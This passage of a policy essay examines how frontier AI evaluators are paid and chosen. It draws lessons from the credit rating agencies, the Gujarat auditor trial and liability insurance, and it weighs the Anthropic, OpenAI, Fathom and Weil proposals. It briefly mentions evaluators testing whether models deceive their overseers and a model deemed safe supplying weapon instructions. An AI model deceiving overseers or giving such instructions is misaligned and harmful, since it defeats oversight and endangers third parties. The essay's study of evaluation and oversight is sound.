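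To discourage developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. The government agencies could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, especially when the stakes are high. The Franken amendment of 2010 would have let a board assign credit rating agencies in a similar way. Anthropic presents random assignment only as an option, so developers would still choose their evaluators under the basic requirement.

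Anthropic also suggests that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. Suppose four developers each put $5 million a year into a common fund, which pays evaluators for the work assigned to them. An evaluator that criticized one of the developers would still receive its fee from the fund. Other suggestions include waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers, and a government body that could eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

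Anthropic's framework opposes giving developers immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability for complying with a federal scheme, so a favorable evaluation would bring no legal protection. It also outlines ways for a government agency to fine a developer or block its models if an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.

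OpenAI's plan gives developers more control, according to Fathom. Developers would hire their own outside auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. A federal center would set the audit method but not the level of safety that models must reach, and the government could give advice but not block a release. Fathom, which advocates licensing, calls OpenAI's plan weaker than both Anthropic's plan and the draft Great American AI Act at separating developers from those who test them.

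OpenAI nevertheless supported both California bills, the Washington Examiner reported in *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. After the governor signed them, the company called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, according to CIO Dive.

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk could lose its own money, whereas an evaluator with a fixed fee gets paid whether or not it is right.

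### How evaluators are funded now

Some of the best-known AI evaluators do not depend on fees from the companies they assess. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free computing credits and access to their models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using or overseeing them, began in 2023 with philanthropic grants.

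This arrangement is neither issuer-pays nor investor-pays, but METR and Apollo still need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models, so a developer can choose its evaluator without paying one. Donors don't have a product awaiting approval, but they may have their own views about AI risk.

Companies that use AI already hire outside auditors voluntarily. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws could be a first step towards more mandatory audits. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by giving the largest developers a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client.

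## How far the rating agencies' failure applies to AI evaluators

The new schemes for recognizing AI evaluators have no track record yet, so the argument that they will repeat the rating agencies' failure depends on how similar the circumstances are. Legal scholars disagree about which circumstances mattered most. Coffee blames the issuer-pays model, while Partnoy blames the rules that rewarded high ratings. If Coffee is right, evaluators that AI developers choose and pay will tend to become lenient even when their approval brings no legal benefit. If Partnoy is right, the danger depends mainly on how much legal weight governments give that approval, and so far they give it little.

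The history of ratings partly supports both views. When the SEC recognized DBRS in 2003, some companies' borrowing costs fell even though DBRS's opinions had not changed, as Partnoy's theory predicts. But after 2011, S&P eased its standards for commercial mortgage securities to win back arrangers, even though Congress had already told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings. Regulators found credit ratings hard to give up, and Partnoy offers them as a warning to policymakers in other fields. An AI evaluation scheme that starts with little legal force could gain more, as the SEC's 1975 definition of recognized rating agencies did when other regulators copied it.

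| Condition | Mortgage ratings before 2008 | AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying clients | 12 arrangers had 80% of the deals in an SEC sample | A handful of leading developers |
| Evidence of a wrong judgment | Defaults, often years later | Repeat tests for some dangers, very little for catastrophic risk |
| Legal benefit of a favorable finding | Lower capital charges, access to regulated buyers | Some weight in court, or no demands for corrective action |
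| Fee after an unfavorable finding | Often little or nothing | The full fee, where the law bans result-based pay |
| Who suffers from an error | Investors first, then the wider economy | Often people who never chose the product |

### Few clients and no default record

Smith and Walter defended the issuer-pays model on the grounds that Moody's had about 5,000 corporate clients, so no single one was worth risking a scandal for. AI evaluators are in a position closer to that of the agencies that rated mortgage securities, because few companies build the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all its clients pay the same amount, an evaluator needs at least seven to stay below 15%, and several competing evaluators could hardly have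 seven each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that evaluators could also earn money from smaller AI companies.

A lenient AI evaluator is also less likely to get caught than a lenient rating agency. Suppose it puts the yearly chance that a developer causes a catastrophe at one in 10,000, when it is really one in 100. Ten years would still pass without a catastrophe 90% of the time, compared with 99.9% if the evaluator were right, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that its judgment was sound. By contrast, about 3% of B-rated companies default each year, so an agency that rates 1,000 of them has about 30 defaults a year to learn from.

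By the rule in Bolton and colleagues' model, an evaluator paid $500,000 with a 1% chance of getting caught would stay honest only if its future business were worth more than $50 million. Fifty million dollars is a lot for a field that, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, employs only a few hundred people full-time.

Evaluators and developers may not agree on what a good result is. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she helps her clients define a good result "a hundred percent of the time". This is sensible when no standard test exists, such as when a carmaker wants to know whether an AI assistant distracts drivers. But it gives the client a say in the standard as well as in the choice of evaluator. Arrangers could negotiate the features of a deal with rating analysts, but not what counted as a default.

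### Why a fixed fee does not remove the pressure

California's SB 813 and the audit section of the FRONTIER Act ban fees that depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator may still favor it in the hope of being hired again.

Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 a year whatever it finds. The developer is 90% likely to renew the contract for another five years after a favorable report, but only 40% likely after a critical one. The renewal is worth $2.5 million, so a favorable report is worth an extra $1.25 million in expected fees. That is more than twice the $500,000 bonus in the earlier example of a contract that SB 813 would forbid. The evaluator has this incentive even if the contract doesn't mention it and the developer makes no threats. Other developers may also use the report to decide whom to hire.

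Brundage and colleagues therefore consider the ban necessary but insufficient. They want developers and evaluators to move towards payment models that avoid direct financial dependence before the sector grows much further, and called for progress by the end of 2026. They do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence about which would work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many evaluators as small and so at risk of depending on the companies they assess.

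Nonprofit evaluators that take no fees avoid this problem, but they want continued access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw that access. Developers often give evaluators only days or weeks to test a model, and they negotiate confidential contracts that govern what evaluators may publish. Losing access might matter more to a nonprofit that studies dangerous models than losing a fee would to a company with other clients, since the nonprofit would have little left to study.

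### Where the comparison is weaker

Before 2008, many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so demand for good ratings was enormous and partly automatic. AI customers face no such restriction, and developers can sell their models without a favorable evaluation, although one might impress business customers or a court. Developers therefore have less reason than securities issuers had to press for leniency.

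Investors in mortgage securities provided some check on the ratings. During the boom they demanded slightly higher yields on deals from large issuers, which suggests they had noticed that the ratings were too generous. AI evaluations have no equivalent price that would show when informed people stop believing them.

Most of the schemes are also voluntary for developers. A developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can go without one, which was often impractical for a bond issuer. But developers that volunteer may want to prove they are safer than their rivals, and a lenient evaluator can't help them do that. S&P entered the market for insurance company ratings with stricter standards than A.M. Best, so there can be demand for a tough assessment. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this incentive to be strict by requiring the largest developers to hire an IVO whether or not anyone trusts its judgment.

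Under the Act, IVOs would report to the government as well as the developer, so a developer could not hide a bad report, but it could still pick an evaluator known for leniency. Current practice is less open. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports on new models often give little detail about outside evaluations and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

The best reason to expect AI evaluators to do better is that other people can repeat some of their work. Investors could not inspect the loan files behind an RMBS, but anyone can test an AI model once its developer releases it. If a user gets instructions for a weapon from a model that an evaluator judged safe, the mistake may become public within days. Public testing does not cover models that developers use only internally. It is also better at exposing missed dangers than at confirming safety, because even a thorough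 evaluation finds only some of the harm a model could do.

### The dispute over licensed competition

The law professor Gabriel Weil applies the lesson of the rating agencies to AI evaluators in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay for the publication AI Frontiers that LawAI reposted. He argues that evaluators that depend on repeat business will grade leniently, and that developers will choose the most lenient one. He expects competition among evaluators to lower their standards, although it is meant to improve their methods. Weil also thinks a shield from lawsuits would make this worse, because a developer that might have to pay for any harm looks for every cheap way to reduce risk, while a shielded developer only has to do what the shield requires.

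Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* predicts a "race to the top". Under its plan, the government sets the required level of safety, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to find good ways of checking whether developers meet it. Developers want approval because customers value it, and IVOs that lose their independence from the industry lose their licenses.

Weil objects that policing IVOs would take a public body with enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments. A government with such a body would have much less reason to use IVOs. This objection is serious but probably goes too far, because a regulator can repeat a small sample of evaluations with a much smaller staff than it would need to conduct them all. Telling a lenient judgment from a reasonable one would be harder, and a regulator might not be able to do it. The SEC's examiners found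 that rating agencies had kept poor records and departed from their models, but the examiners had neither the power nor any agreed method to decide whether a rating was too high.

Both sides also appeal to the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical and other products. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fathom cites UL as a precedent for IVOs. Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, and people still trust its mark. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He thinks the present arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they insist on proper testing. But much of the risk from AI falls on third parties, such as a company hit by a cyberattack from someone else's AI model.

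His explanation of UL's success is incomplete, because the people who bought mortgage securities also bore the losses, yet the ratings were still unreliable. Regulated investors had their own reasons to want high grades, and the faults in the securities took years to appear. Faults in a toaster appear sooner, and its buyer gets no regulatory reward for owning it. For AI evaluators, this suggests that how quickly mistakes are discovered matters as well as who suffers from them.

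The two camps agree on more than this exchange implies. Fathom has conceded that competition suits voluntary evaluation better than mandatory evaluation of catastrophic risks. Weil and a member of Fathom's staff are also among the more than 40 contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which warns that evaluators who compete for developers' contracts may end up "rubber stamping" their work. (The contributors did not all endorse every claim in the paper.)

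### A trial with factories in Gujarat

An experiment in pollution control tested what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and sent the results to the regulator.

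The system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could remove auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements.

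The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years and had four parts:

- The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
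- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges repeated readings at a sample of these factories as well, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems at that point. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

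| | Factory chose and paid | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories the economists had assigned to them, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors signing up for the better-paid work.

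The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a fall of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the effect comes from several extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations when the economists cap the highest readings. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed.

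The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat readings. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor might still invent the results. They also found that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though they had no randomized comparison for it.

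A good reputation did not solve the problem either. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the same economists found that some auditors in Gujarat did good work even though the general standard was poor. Factories that hired these auditors received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that the auditors may have used their reputation to protect selected clients from the regulator, though they call the evidence only broadly consistent with this. If they are right, these auditors were selling their reputation for honesty, as rating agencies do in Mathis and colleagues' model.

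In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to factories, so regulators cannot steer work to a favored firm, and factories pay a fixed price.

### Could evaluators of AI work the same way?

In the earlier example, random assignment would remove the $1.25 million advantage of a favorable report, because the developer could no longer decide whether to renew the evaluator's contract. Congress considered a similar plan for credit ratings in the Franken amendment, and Anthropic has proposed random assignment as an option for AI. The results in Gujarat make a good case for trying it, with three reservations.

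First, an engineer can check a reading of a chimney's emissions by measuring them again. A second evaluator could similarly repeat a test of whether a model helps users write malicious software, provided the developer has not changed the model since the first test. (Evaluators report that developers sometimes change models even during an evaluation.) But repeating a test cannot establish whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the FRONTIER Act would ask IVOs to judge. An accuracy bonus for such judgments could easily reward evaluators for agreeing with each other.

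Random assignment also requires enough competent evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. AI safety evaluation has a handful of organizations, often specializing in one kind of risk. A lottery could send a biosecurity question to a group that studies deception. The regulator could prevent this by first sorting evaluators by specialty, but that might leave only one or two candidates for each job.

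Finally, the auditors in Gujarat were mostly hiding or failing to collect information that they knew how to get. Assigning auditors and taking repeat readings work well against that problem, but would have done much less about the rating agencies' shared belief that house prices would keep rising. Similarly, assigning evaluators to AI developers won't help catch a danger that every evaluator overlooks.

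The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. Honest AI evaluations will have less effect if a developer faces no consequences for a bad result.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Weil's alternative is mandatory liability insurance for AI developers. The insurer would take the evaluator's place or hire an evaluator itself. It could charge careful developers less and make coverage depend on safety improvements. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not need to judge AI models itself.

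Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives a favorable precedent. With very little data, insurers of American nuclear plants estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of reactor operation. This turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated once every 20,000 years. Insurers also inspected plants and rated their safety. Trout works for a company that develops AI insurance, but the example is still impressive.

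The bond insurers MBIA and Ambac are a less encouraging precedent. For a fee, they promised to make the payments on a bond if the issuer failed to. They started with municipal bonds, which rarely default, and later also guaranteed mortgage securities and CDOs. They had exactly the incentive that Weil recommends, since they would lose their own capital if they judged wrongly, but they still misjudged the securities. Both lost their AAA ratings in 2008, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. AIG made the same mistake when it sold protection on CDOs.

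These companies had a financial reason to be accurate, but that did not help them know how likely house prices were to fall everywhere at once. They collected yearly fees for guaranteeing securities on which they seemed almost certain never to have to pay, much as an AI insurer might collect premiums for a catastrophe that has never happened. An insurer can survive many unrelated mistakes, but one wrong assumption about mortgages caused losses on hundreds of these companies' guarantees at once. A flaw in one widely used AI model could likewise cause losses on many of an AI insurer's policies at the same time.

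The case of the bond insurers is consistent with Weil's proposal, because he says that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification. He also wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover. The rating agencies helped decide how much capital the bond insurers needed for a AAA rating, so the same misjudgment about mortgages weakened both the securities and the companies that guaranteed them. An AI regulator would have to set capital requirements using different risk estimates from the ones insurers use to price their policies. That would require some of the expertise that Weil hopes the government can do without.

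Insurance works least well for the largest disasters. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then $10 billion a year. An insurer with $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It has little reason to charge more, and its premium would reflect just 0.5% of the expected harm. Weil accepts this limit. For such risks, he would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would make all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay something for the risks they took even when no catastrophe followed. He cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the sort of incident that reveals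 the same weaknesses a catastrophe would.

An insurer also wants to reduce its payouts, which does not always reduce harm. Trout acknowledges that after some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim companies, because the findings might prove negligence. The companies then learned less about how to prevent another attack. He wants laws that require disclosure and assign liability clearly, so that insurers gain less from hiding evidence.

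There may not be enough insurance available to make it mandatory. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much coverage as they want. He suggests that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care whether its rivals were reckless. But the mutual would have to assess its own owners' models, although no single owner would control its board.

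### Public evaluators and their limits

A government could instead employ the evaluators, who would then not need fees from developers or have to win their business. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and along with its American counterpart it has had deeper access to unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models than most outside groups. But developers grant this access voluntarily, so unless a law requires it, a public evaluator also depends on their cooperation. Governments also rarely publish much about their evaluations.

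Public agencies generally cannot match private salaries for the specialists they need. They can also fail without any conflict of interest over fees. Gujarat introduced private audits because its own inspectors seemed unable to enforce the pollution rules. In the case of nuclear power, the government's estimate of the risk was far more optimistic than the insurers'. After the mortgage crisis, American insurance regulators stopped letting insurers choose their assessors, but then set capital charges so low that insurers had no need to shop for a lenient one. A government that wants its AI companies to outcompete foreign ones might be tempted to be similarly lenient.

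A small public body could still help by repeating a sample of private evaluators' tests. The engineering colleges did this in Gujarat. They were well placed to be strict because the rules never allowed them to audit those factories themselves, and they had no clients among the factories to lose.
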